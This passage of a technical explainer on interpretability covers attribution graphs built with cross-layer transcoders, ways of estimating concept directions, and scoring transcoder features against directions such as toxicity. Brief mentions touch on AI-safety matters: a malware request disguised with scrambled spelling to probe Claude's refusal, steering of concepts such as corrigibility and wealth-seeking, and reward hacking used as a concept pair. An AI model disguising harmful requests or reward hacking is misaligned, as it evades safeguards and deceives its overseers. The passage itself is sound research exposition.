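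Suppose feature s is in layer 1 with activation 0.5, and its decoder vectors are (1, 0) for layer 1, (0.5, 1) for layer 2 and (2, 2) for layer 3. The target feature is in layer 3 at the same token, with encoder vector (2, 1). It reads its input before layer 3's output is added, so the layer 3 decoder vector doesn't affect this edge. Ignoring attention and rescaling, the other two decoder vectors add up to (1.5, 1), whose dot product with (2, 1) is 4, so the edge weight is 0.5 × 4 = 2. If the target also receives 0.7 from a token embedding and −0.4 from an error term, its value before the threshold is 2 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 2.3.

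Researchers compute all the edges into one target with a single backward pass through the original model, holding every nonlinearity fixed. A backward pass is the procedure that computes gradients in training.

### Reading the graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the less important ones. They drop the signs of the edge weights, scale each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix A. The total influence of each node on each other node is then

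B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. They keep the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes. Because the signs are gone, a high influence can mean that a node promotes the output or that it suppresses it.

The same matrix shows how much of the graph the features explain. Suppose an output token gets 70% of its input from a feature and 30% from an error term, and the feature gets 60% of its input from an embedding and 40% from another error term. The embedding's influence on the output is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the error terms account for the other 0.58. The graph's replacement score is the share of influence that comes from embeddings, here 0.42. A related measure, the completeness score, gives partial credit for the share of input to the most important nodes that doesn't come from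 error terms.

Ameisen and colleagues describe in detail a graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Features for each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" connect to features that promote the word's initial in the right position, and these connect to features that promote "DAG". Three separate features responded to "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. All three had positive edges to the same later features, so the researchers grouped them by hand into what they call a supernode. When they flipped the sign of the activations in a word's supernode, the features for that word's initial weakened, as expected from the graph.

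For other prompts, the graphs left out important steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B", for 1945, to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this answer to a feature active on tokens that follow "(b)". It did not show how the model selected 1945, because the selection happened through attention and the method takes attention patterns as given. For a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph did not show what caused the model's refusal.

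As with per-layer transcoders, part of each edge doesn't depend on the prompt. For the direct route along the residual stream, ignoring rescaling, this fixed part is the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for the layers in between. Ameisen and colleagues hoped to use these fixed weights to map the model's circuits across all prompts. But for a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest fixed weights were to features with no clear connection to games. Because millions of features share the residual stream, some pairs of vectors line up by accident.

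They got more sensible results by multiplying each fixed weight V by a measure of how active the source s is when the target t is active:

V × average(aₛ aₜ) / average(aₜ)

This filtered out many unrelated features. It also hides inhibition, because two features are never active together if one reliably switches the other off.

### Against per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders on measures of fit, sparsity and interpretability. With the same number of features, CLTs did better on every measure, but this comparison is unfair because CLTs have far more parameters. With equal training compute, CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others, even without saving compute on inactive features. A CLT needs fewer features in total to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each feature requires.

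The largest gains were in the replacement score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the CLT's graph scored 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders' graph scored 0.37. Their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length may explain much of this pattern. If features account for 80% of the input at every step, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. So a CLT could raise its replacement score just by shortening the paths, which is an improvement only if the model's own computation takes equally few steps.

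In a more controlled comparison from the joint report on circuit tracing, Lindsey and colleagues trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small for 100 million tokens. The per-layer transcoders had 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs had 32,768. These widths give them about the same number of parameters, because in a 12-layer model a CLT has 90 matrices (12 encoders and 78 decoders) and per-layer transcoders have 24 in total. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores on 260 test prompts when at most a few hundred features were active per token, though the report describes per-layer transcoders as "not dramatically worse". CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta.

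The same report found that one measure of quality can improve while another gets worse. Fine-tuning a set of per-layer transcoders with skip connections to match GPT-2's output probabilities lowered the KL divergence from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705. Adding skip connections reduced the reconstruction error on GPT-2 without raising the replacement score. This was surprising because a skip connection carries earlier features' writes forward through later layers, much as the extra decoders of a CLT do. The report lists as open questions why cross-layer connections help and what they correspond to in the underlying model.

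The two designs differ less on image models. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) compares them, with the same kind of sparsity, on ViT-B/32, a transformer that classifies images. They gave very similar classification accuracy when they replaced the MLPs. Both stayed close to the original in the last few layers but did much worse when they replaced every layer at every position. The paper continues with CLTs because they make the contributions from one layer to another explicit, not because they fit better.

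### Open tools and replications

Anthropic's CLTs are for models that outsiders can't inspect, so independent checks depend on open ones. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote circuit-tracer, the most widely used tool. According to its page on PyPI, the Python package index, it computes attribution graphs for models with trained transcoders, displays them in a browser, and lets users set features to chosen values and see how the output changes. It began with per-layer transcoders and now supports CLTs too. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate library.

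By the time of the joint report, users had made more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website that runs the method without any local setup. One graph showed how Gemma-2-2B completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active first, followed by features that promote "Austin". The graph also showed shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin.

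Training a CLT also takes less compute than it used to. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a training library and reports results for a Llama-3.2-1B CLT with 65,536 features per layer. Training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 GPUs (136 GPU-hours). Across this model and GPT-2, the library's CLTs explained roughly 70–80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95. These scores are higher than those from the telephone prompt, but the models and prompts differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the open CLTs are better.

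*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, tests a CLT on a task whose mechanism researchers had already partly worked out. The task, completing a year, comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien, who had found individual MLP neurons in GPT-2 that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, whatever the starting year is. Goodfire used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and trained a CLT with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small. About 79 features were active per token, and the CLT reached 59% token accuracy, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results.

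The CLT's features were harder to summarise. In ordinary text, the most influential feature for one of the likely answers was active just before later years in passages full of dates, as a "greater than" feature should be. Goodfire then varied the starting year and measured the feature's direct effect on each possible answer, using the sum of its decoder vectors over all later layers. The feature promoted large numbers regardless of the starting year, and favoured 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another feature affected the output only for starting years from 6 to 14 and mainly promoted years between 10 and 30. A third promoted even numbers after odd ones, which does not help with the task.

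Goodfire chose these features from a graph for 1711 alone, so it's not surprising that some work only near 11. The direct effect also leaves out anything a feature does through other features, which may be why the first feature's direct effect didn't match the texts that activated it. Still, someone who labelled that feature from those texts would have expected it to compare two years, and its direct effect showed no sign of a comparison.

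CLTs have also been used to study multilingual text. A model might represent "small" and "petit" with separate features or with a shared one, and graphs for the same sentence in two languages can show which features appear in both. Anthropic's researchers used CLTs to look for shared features in a companion study to *Circuit Tracing*, also from 2025. They report that Claude 3.5 Haiku combines language-specific circuits with abstract circuits that work across languages, and that the abstract ones are more common in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

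## What a concept direction is and how it is estimated

Researchers train a transcoder without naming any concept in advance, so they need a separate estimate of the toxicity direction to look for toxicity among its features. They usually get this estimate by comparing the model's activations at a single layer on toxic and non-toxic texts.

### A hypothesis that can be false

This procedure returns a vector for any two sets of texts, even two random halves of the same set. Treating the vector as the model's representation of a concept requires assuming some form of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, show that researchers use this name for claims of very different strength. The strong version, that every feature a network uses is a direction, has known counterexamples, such as recurrent networks that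 encode a token's position in the length of a vector. The weak version, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute, because failing to find a direction for one concept doesn't rule out directions for others.

Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about a concept direction is testable only when it specifies a model, a place in the model, a definition of the concept and a dataset. They list three kinds of claim. The two familiar ones are that a direction can measure a concept and that it can steer it. The third, from Park, Choe and Veitch, is that pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept have activations that differ along a shared direction.

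*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the same work and also requires that moving along the direction not change the probabilities of other concepts.

How well a linear probe detects a concept can depend on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes, which predict a label from a weighted sum of the activations, were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white. When researchers trained the probes to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's, accuracy reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Results can also depend on how often the concept appears in text. In two language models, researchers found linear representations of common relations such as country and capital, but not of rarer ones such as company and chief executive.

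Lee and colleagues review proofs that concepts are represented as linear directions, but these proofs apply only to the last layer, just before the model scores the next token. Transcoder features read and write throughout the model, so the proofs don't cover the earlier layers these features use.

### Difference of means and linear probes

The simplest estimate is the difference of means:

v = average of x over texts with the concept − average of x over texts without it

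where x is the activation vector at the chosen layer. The main alternative is a linear probe, usually a logistic regression, which models the probability that a text has the concept as

P(concept | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels, and the direction is w divided by its length.

The two methods can give different directions on the same data. Suppose toxic texts have mean activation (1, 0) and clean texts have mean (0, 0), so v = (1, 0). In both sets, each entry has variance 1 and the two entries have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both rise with informality. If the activations in each set follow a normal distribution with this covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe is

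w = Σ⁻¹v, which points along (1, −0.8)

The probe gives weight to the second entry, even though its average is the same in both sets, because it shows how much of the shared variation a text has. Subtracting 0.8 times that entry removes most of the shared variation from the score. The gap between the average scores stays at 1 while the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6. With a threshold halfway between the averages, accuracy rises from 69% to 80%. The cosine similarity between v and w is 0.78.

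Both vectors are valid, but the difference of means describes how the activations change on average when the concept is present, while the probe describes how best to detect it. Steering with the probe's vector would lower the second entry, even though toxic texts don't differ from clean ones in that way in this example.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, put the distinction mathematically. The difference of means is a displacement and the probe is a readout, and they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If x′ = Ax, the displacement becomes Av and the readout becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw. Doubling the scale of the second entry in the example leaves v at (1, 0) but changes w to (1, −0.4). The cosine similarity rises from 0.78 to 0.93, although the probe gives every text the same score as before. (A transcoder feature has both kinds of vector,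 since its encoder vector is a readout and its decoder vectors are displacements.)

A cosine therefore depends on a choice of how to measure angles. That choice is arbitrary for the queries and keys inside an attention head, because stretching the queries along one direction and shrinking the keys along it by the same factor changes the angles but not the model's output. Yao and colleagues note that this rescaling doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out comparing angles there. Some researchers instead use the causal inner product, which is meant to place independent concepts at right angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) computes it as a · Σ⁻¹b, where Σ is now the covariance of the vectors that the model uses to score output tokens. But as Lee and colleagues point out, random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles anyway.

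### How far the two methods agree

On real activations, the difference of means and the logistic-regression vector are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for honesty and compassion in two models, using 50 training scenarios for each trait. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two estimates, averaged over layers.

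| | Compassion | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.80 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues attribute the low cosine to greater overlap between Qwen's honest and dishonest activations, which means that a probe direction rotated away from the difference of means classifies more examples correctly.

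The close agreement elsewhere may partly reflect the small dataset. Fifty examples per class give a poor estimate of the covariance of vectors with thousands of entries. Logistic regression also usually includes a penalty on large weights, and a strong enough penalty makes the probe point along the difference of means when the classes are of equal size.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

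A direction that detects a concept well can still have the opposite of the intended effect when a researcher steers with it. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, looked for such cases in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, using five concepts: corrigibility (accepting correction), wealth-seeking, myopia (favouring the short term), refusal and truthfulness. They computed the difference of means at the output of each attention head. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

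They then steered each head with an AUC above 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) at more than 40 strengths, positive and negative, and recorded how strongly the model favoured multiple-choice answers that express the concept. In all 15 combinations of model and concept, they found vectors that detected the concept but suppressed it when added. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen had an AUC of 0.97, yet the model's wealth-seeking score fell steadily as the steering strength increased.

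For each combination, Torop and colleagues selected the three inverted and three regular vectors with the largest effects, 90 in total, and measured them again on separate test questions. Because of this selection, the experiment shows that inverted vectors exist in all three models but not how common they are. It also covers only the outputs of single heads, so the rate in the residual stream could be quite different.

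Adding a regular vector tended to raise the concept scores in later heads that detect the same concept, while adding an inverted one tended to lower them. The average change in these scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.91, and its sign alone classified 81% of the vectors correctly. Torop and colleagues used the sign to correct an existing method that steers many heads at once, flipping any vector that lowered the later scores. This improved steering in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

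They treat the effect on later heads as something to be explained rather than as an explanation. One possible cause is a head that responds to a concept by writing output that suppresses it, like the neurons that seem to detect a direction and subtract it.

### The same emotion in words and pictures

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* that two directions representing the same concept may not have a high cosine similarity. They estimated directions for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in three models that take both text and images as input. For each emotion, they averaged the activations, subtracted the average over all six emotions, and removed the main directions of variation in neutral examples. They did this separately for three sets of stories and four sets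 of images.

Within each model, the text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31 over 36 comparisons. Xing and colleagues also tested whether the emotions were related to each other in the same way in the text vectors as in the image vectors. They fitted a rotation to align five of the text vectors with their image counterparts, then applied it to the sixth. For three of the four image sets, the cosine similarity for the held-out emotion was 0.29 to 0.53, and it exceeded a control with shuffled emotions in all 27 comparisons. For RAF-DB, a set of real faces, it was 0.08 to 0.21 and exceeded the control in only four of nine comparisons.

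Xing and colleagues also added the text vectors to the activations at the image positions. This shifted the model's reading of a face towards the chosen emotion about as well as the image vectors did.

For example, suppose later layers use only the first entry of a vector. Then (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.2, while (1, 10) and (−1, 10) have opposite effects, although their cosine similarity is 0.98. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a high cosine similarity is far above chance, so it is good evidence that two vectors are related. But cosine similarity alone cannot show whether the model uses them in the same way.

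### Choices that change the vector

Directions and their usefulness differ from layer to layer. Herbster and colleagues found that honesty steering worked best at around layer 26 of Llama's 80 layers. A direction from that layer might match a feature that reads from the same layer but miss one that reads from a much later layer, even if both respond to honesty.

Token position matters because many estimates average activations over a whole passage. If a feature fires only on a one-token insult in a 40-token passage, its contribution to the average is a fortieth of its contribution at that token. A direction estimated from averaged activations may therefore give more weight to features that stay active throughout the passage.

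The contrast set has at least as much influence. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) used language models to write about two million stories for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as genuine goal pursuit and reward hacking (earning credit without doing the task). They define a direction by the pair, because the same concept paired with a different opposite can give a different vector. Prompt format mattered less. Across five ways of presenting the stories to Qwen3-8B, the vectors from any two formats had an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97.

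Topic and style can also leak into the difference. Suppose toxicity shifts the activations by (1, 0) and informal style shifts them by (0, 2). If 80% of the toxic texts and 30% of the clean ones are informal, the difference of means is

(1, 0) + (0.8 − 0.3) × (0, 2) = (1, 1)

The direction (1, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the toxicity shift, and a feature for informality would match it just as well as a feature for toxicity. Collecting more texts of the same kind only makes the estimate of (1, 1) more precise.

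Matched pairs reduce this problem. Scherbakov and colleagues had the generator write one setup and then two stories from it, and Herbster and colleagues used honest and dishonest prompts that differed only in a closing instruction. For Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues paired toxic sentences with cleaned-up versions. These pairs hold the topic fixed, but cleaning up a sentence may also make it more formal.

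### Concepts that need more than one dimension

The difference of means is always a single vector, even if the concept needs several. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation as truly multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into parts that are statistically independent (as latitude and longitude might be) or parts that are never active together (as breeds of dog might be).

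To find such representations, they grouped SAE features with similar decoder vectors and looked at what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week in order around a circle. Numbering Monday as 0, day k lies roughly at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

A direction pointing at Monday gives Monday a score of 1 but gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, 0.62. Any other single direction either gives some days the same score or puts them in the wrong order, so recovering the circle takes two numbers.

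Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circle on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 prompts correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 prompts correctly, so finding a circle does not show that the model can calculate with it. The circle is still linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, but it contradicts the claim that every representation is one-dimensional.

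The points between the days on the ring may not mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" moved the activation towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous scale of time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by similar amounts to clock times. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

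Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. They caution that concepts such as colour might behave differently, because weekdays are inherently discrete. If they are right about weekdays, a single feature could reasonably represent Monday, but no single feature could represent the whole weekday concept.

Toxicity could pose a similar problem. If threats, slurs and mockery had directions of equal length at right angles to one another, and were equally common in the toxic texts, the difference of means would point along the average of the three directions. Its cosine similarity with each would be 0.58, so a feature that matched the slur direction exactly would look like a mediocre match for toxicity.

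### What a mismatch can show

Even when a concept has only one dimension and the texts have no confounds, a direction estimated from a limited number of texts contains random error. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this error by estimating each direction twice, from separate sets of stories. With eight stories for each side of a pair, the two estimates had a median cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. These estimates still separated new stories with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, so good detection is weak evidence that a direction is precise.

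The agreement between two estimates also limits how well any feature can match. Write each estimate as v + e, where v is the true difference of means and e is its error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the errors are roughly at right angles to v and to each other, so

cosine between two estimates: c = |v|² / (|v|² + |e|²)

cosine between one estimate and v: |v| / √(|v|² + |e|²) = √c

For c between 0.39 and 0.47, √c is between 0.62 and 0.69, so a feature whose decoder vector pointed exactly along v would score only about 0.65 against an eight-story estimate. Using 128 stories, sixteen times as many, should reduce |e|² by a factor of 16, which predicts c between 0.91 and 0.93. Scherbakov and colleagues found the same range, and with 500 stories on each side the two estimates agreed at 0.994 or higher.

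A researcher who finds no good match for a toxicity direction can run the same check by splitting the texts in half, estimating the direction from each half, and comparing the results. If the two estimates disagree, the mismatch may come from error in the direction rather than from the dictionary. The direction could still be wrong if they agree, because a confound such as informality would be in both halves. Detecting the confound requires new texts with different topics and styles. Until the direction passes both tests, a low cosine is weak evidence against a feature representing toxicity. Even with a precise direction, a high cosine links the feature only to the difference between two sets of texts, which may not be toxicity.

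## Comparing feature vectors with a concept direction

Once researchers have a reliable toxicity direction, they can search a dictionary for features that line up with it. The search has seven steps:

1. Choose the layer, and the point within it, at which to compare vectors.
2. Correct the feature vectors for the model's rescaling.
3. Choose what to compare: a feature's encoder vector or what it writes.
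4. Compute the alignment score, which is the cosine similarity between that vector and the concept direction.
5. Rank the features by score.
6. Check whether chance could produce a top score this high.
7. Read the texts on which the top features are active.

Ranking the features requires only the weights and the concept direction, without any text. For the 425,984 features of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Gemma-2-2B, this takes about a billion multiplications, which a laptop can do in seconds. Choosing the right vectors and interpreting the scores are harder.

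### The layer and the rescaling

Palit and colleagues chose the layer where the average concept score of texts with the concept rose most from one layer to the next. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, this was layer 22 of 26, counting from zero. They preferred this rule to choosing the layer with the most accurate classification, because a late layer can still carry information that the model computed much earlier. But their rule can favor late layers, since stream vectors tend to grow longer with depth and can raise the raw score steeply even if the angle to the direction stays the same.

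The 90% accuracy they report for toxicity at this layer also comes from a different vector than the one they used to trace features. They classified sentences with the difference of means after correcting it for the covariance of the activations, but traced features with the uncorrected version.

The point in the layer where the direction is estimated matters because a CLT feature reads the residual stream after its layer's attention sublayer has written to it but before the MLP has. By the end of the layer, the stream also contains that MLP's output. A direction estimated there is suitable for testing what features write, but testing what they read needs a direction estimated at the MLP's input.

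The encoder vector also reads the rescaled stream, whereas researchers often estimate concept directions on the raw one. Gemma and Llama models divide the stream vector x by a number r (its root mean square) and then multiply each entry by a learned factor. If g is the list of these factors, the feature computes

e · (g ⊙ x / r) = (g ⊙ e) · x / r

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. In the raw stream, the feature therefore reads along g ⊙ e, not e. Suppose e is (1, 1), g is (2, 0.5) and the concept direction is (1, 0). The cosine is 0.71 without the correction and 0.97 with it. Gemma 2 also rescales each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so if a transcoder predicts the output before this step, its decoder vectors need a similar correction.

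### Reading, writing and supplying the concept

One cosine can blur three different questions about a feature.

| Question | What to compute |
|---|---|
| Does it read the concept? | Cosine between its encoder vector and the direction |
| Does it write the concept? | Cosine between what it writes and the direction |
| Does it supply much of the concept on this prompt? | Projection contribution: its activation times the dot product of what it writes with the direction |

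For reading, let v be the difference of means before anyone scales it to length 1. Then

e · v = average of e · x over toxic texts − average of e · x over clean texts

so this dot product is the average amount by which toxicity raises the feature's value before the threshold (ignoring the division by r). It doesn't show whether the feature fires. If the averages, including the bias, are −8 on toxic texts and −10 on clean ones, e · v is 2 and a typical text of either kind leaves the feature off. A modest cosine doesn't rule out good detection either. In the earlier example with correlated entries, the best linear detector had a cosine of only 0.78 with the difference of means.

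A feature can read a concept without writing it. For example, it might detect an insult and write a direction that promotes an apology. Another feature might respond only to one slur but write strongly along the toxicity direction. A feature with a negative decoder cosine, such as −0.6, lowers the toxicity score whenever it is active.

Neither cosine takes the feature's activation into account. Suppose two features have decoder vectors of length 1. One has a cosine of 0.9 with the direction and an activation of 0.1, so it contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 to the score. The other has a cosine of 0.3 and an activation of 5, so it contributes 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, almost 17 times as much. In a CLT, decoder vectors also differ in length, and a longer vector contributes proportionally more.

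Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, ranked SAE features against a truth direction with and without using activations. They used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an SAE with 16,384 features, and prompts that told the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. The ranking without activations used only the dot product between each feature's decoder vector and the direction. For the other, they trained a mask to reproduce the truth score from the contributions of as few features as possible. Only three features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

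Removing the 16 best-aligned features changed the truth score by about 16%, while removing the mask's 16 features changed it by about 40%. Removing the mask's features also flipped the model's answer on 17.6% of statements, compared with 6.1% for the best-aligned features. Tiwari and colleagues fitted the mask to activations from the same kind of prompts, so its advantage might be smaller on other text. They also tested only one main case.

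The same experiment shows how much a ranking can depend on the direction. Tiwari and colleagues left logistic regression out of their main analysis because its top features changed with the penalty on large weights. Training accuracy was at least 98% at every setting, but of the 30 top features without a penalty, about 23 remained in the top 30 with a weak penalty and only about 4 with the strongest.

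### What a CLT feature has written by layer m

Because a CLT feature writes to several layers, the relevant vector for a direction estimated at the MLP input in layer m is the sum of everything the feature has written by then. If feature i reads in layer k, this accumulated decoder is

Dᵢ(m) = dᵢ(k) + dᵢ(k + 1) + … + dᵢ(m − 1)

where dᵢ(ℓ) is the feature's decoder vector for layer ℓ. As with the edges of an attribution graph, the sum leaves out what the feature writes to layer m itself. At the same token position, the feature's direct contribution to the stream is its activation times Dᵢ(m).

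Comparing the decoder vectors one at a time can give a misleading answer. Suppose the concept direction is (0, 1) and a feature in layer 3 writes (2, 1) to layer 3, (−1, 1) to layer 4 and (−1, 1) to layer 5. The separate cosines are 0.45, 0.71 and 0.71. The accumulated decoder is

- (2, 1) by layer 4, with cosine 0.45
- (1, 2) by layer 5, with cosine 0.89
- (0, 3) by layer 6, with cosine 1

The feature's decoder vectors sum to a vector exactly along the concept direction, although none of them points along it individually. Conversely, a feature that writes (0, 1) to one layer and (0, −1) to the next has a cosine of 1 with the concept direction in the first layer but no net effect after the second.

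### The parts of a concept score

Projection contributions also show how much of a score comes from the features at all. Let h be the raw stream vector at one token position just before the MLP in layer m. It is the sum of the token's embedding, the attention outputs of layers 1 to m and the MLP outputs of layers 1 to m − 1. Each of those MLP outputs equals

y(ℓ) = a₁d₁(ℓ) + a₂d₂(ℓ) + … + b(ℓ) + ε(ℓ)

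where the sum covers every feature that writes to layer ℓ, b(ℓ) is the CLT's constant vector for that layer (zero in some versions), and ε(ℓ) is the error term. Adding up the layers and grouping the terms by feature turns each feature's decoder vectors into its accumulated decoder. Taking the dot product with the concept direction c then gives

c · h = c · embedding
  + c · (sum of attention outputs)
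  + a₁(c · D₁(m)) + a₂(c · D₂(m)) + …
  + c · (sum of constant vectors)
  + c · (sum of errors)

As in a local replacement model, the error terms make this exact however poor the CLT is. On some prompt, the five parts might be 0.8, 4.1, 5.9, 0.5 and 0.7, for a score of 12. The features supply about half of it, but even the top-ranked feature might contribute only 1.5, an eighth of the total. The attention part includes information copied from other tokens, and features wrote some of that information there. Tracing those routes, or a feature's effects through other features, requires an attribution graph.

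A raw score has no natural zero, since part of it may come from a vector that is present on all texts. Palit and colleagues found an average reasoning score of −21.4 on the reasoning prompts they tested. They suggest that the final token lacked a reasoning signal, but such a vector could also make the score negative.

Comparing toxic texts with clean ones removes any such offset. If c is v divided by its length, the average score on toxic texts exceeds the average on clean texts by exactly |v|. Feature i's share of this gap is

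(average of aᵢ on toxic texts − average of aᵢ on clean texts) × (c · Dᵢ(m))

A feature that is equally active on both sets of texts contributes nothing to the gap, even if it adds a lot to every score. Palit and colleagues found a feature like this for sentiment. It was the most informative feature in their analysis and appeared in 87 of 100 cases, but its activation was almost the same on positive and negative prompts. They concluded that it probably detects the type of text.

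### How high a cosine chance produces

The chance level is the size of cosine expected between a fixed direction and a random vector of length 1 in n dimensions. Rotating the space so that the fixed direction becomes the first axis doesn't change the angle between them, so their cosine is the first entry of the random vector. The squares of the vector's n entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/n. Since the cosine has a mean of 0, its standard deviation is 1/√n. In Gemma-2-2B, where n is 2,304, this is 1/48, or about 0.021.

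The top-ranked feature is the best of many, though, and the highest of N random cosines is roughly

√(2 ln N) / √n

With 425,984 features, this is 5.09 × 0.021, or about 0.11. The formula slightly overestimates the typical maximum, which is nearer 0.10 and exceeds 0.11 only about 3% of the time. A feature with a cosine of 0.15 would therefore be very unlikely to arise by chance from evenly spread directions. It would still be a poor match, because the squared cosine is 0.02, so the feature's direction accounts for only 2% of the squared length of the concept direction.

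Real activations vary far more along some directions than others. Random error in a difference of means falls mostly along the high-variance directions, and a dictionary trained to reduce squared error also tends to place its decoder vectors there. A decoder vector can therefore align with the difference of means for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

This can raise the chance level a lot. Suppose 100 of the 2,304 dimensions hold 90% of the variance, split equally, and the rest share the other 10%. Two random vectors with this covariance typically have a cosine of about 0.09 in absolute value. The highest of 425,984 such cosines would be around 0.4, so a top score of 0.3 would be unremarkable.

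For a covariance-matched baseline, a researcher draws random directions with the same covariance as the activations, runs the search for each one and records the top score. For a shuffled baseline with paired sentences, the researcher swaps the toxic and clean labels in a random half of the pairs, estimates the direction again and repeats the search. If the real top score beats the top scores from, say, 99% of the shuffles, random differences between the texts are unlikely to explain it. If the researcher tried several layers or compared both encoder and decoder vectors, each shuffle should repeat all of those comparisons, since each extra one makes a high score by chance more likely.

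Shuffling does not rule out confounds. If the direction also encodes informality, a feature for informality will easily beat the shuffled scores. Another check is to compare the feature with directions for unrelated concepts, because a feature that ranks near the top for toxicity, sport and French alike probably isn't specific to any of them.

### Reading down the ranking

A cut-off can take into account the gap between the best and second-best matches. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses such a cut-off to find features that represent a single token. It compares each decoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. A feature qualifies if its best cosine exceeds 0.2 and the gap between its best and second-best cosines is in the top 1% for its layer.

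The comparison selected 2,872 features across 32 layers of a Llama model. All of them were active on the predicted token at least once in 4,096 test sequences. This is weak evidence of a match, because a feature could fire on the token once and on other words thousands of times. Switching the features off lowered the predicted token's score in 88.3% of cases, which is stronger evidence that the matches were meaningful.

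A broader concept may have no single best-matching feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) used several methods to rank SAE features for sentiment in Gemma-2-2B by how their activations differed between the two kinds of text. The features' cosines with a probe direction fell roughly exponentially down these rankings, so the rankings and the probe agreed on the top few features. Some features much further down also had high cosines, and several of these were closely related to higher-ranked features but activated more weakly.

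The texts that activate a feature can show why its score is high. Palit and colleagues estimated their truthfulness direction partly from statements about cities, and one of the most informative features for the truthfulness score fires on the names of cities and countries. It helps detect false statements such as "The Capital of France is Berlin", but nothing in the texts that activate it suggests that it would detect a false statement about chemistry. Weakly activating texts are worth reading too, because a feature's strongest examples are often its most uniform.

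### Describing a direction with several features

If no single feature matches well, a few together might. A sparse decomposition approximates the concept direction as

c ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

where all but a few of the coefficients z are zero. One way to find them is gradient pursuit, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one whose decoder vector has the largest dot product with the part of c not yet explained, adjusting the coefficients each time.

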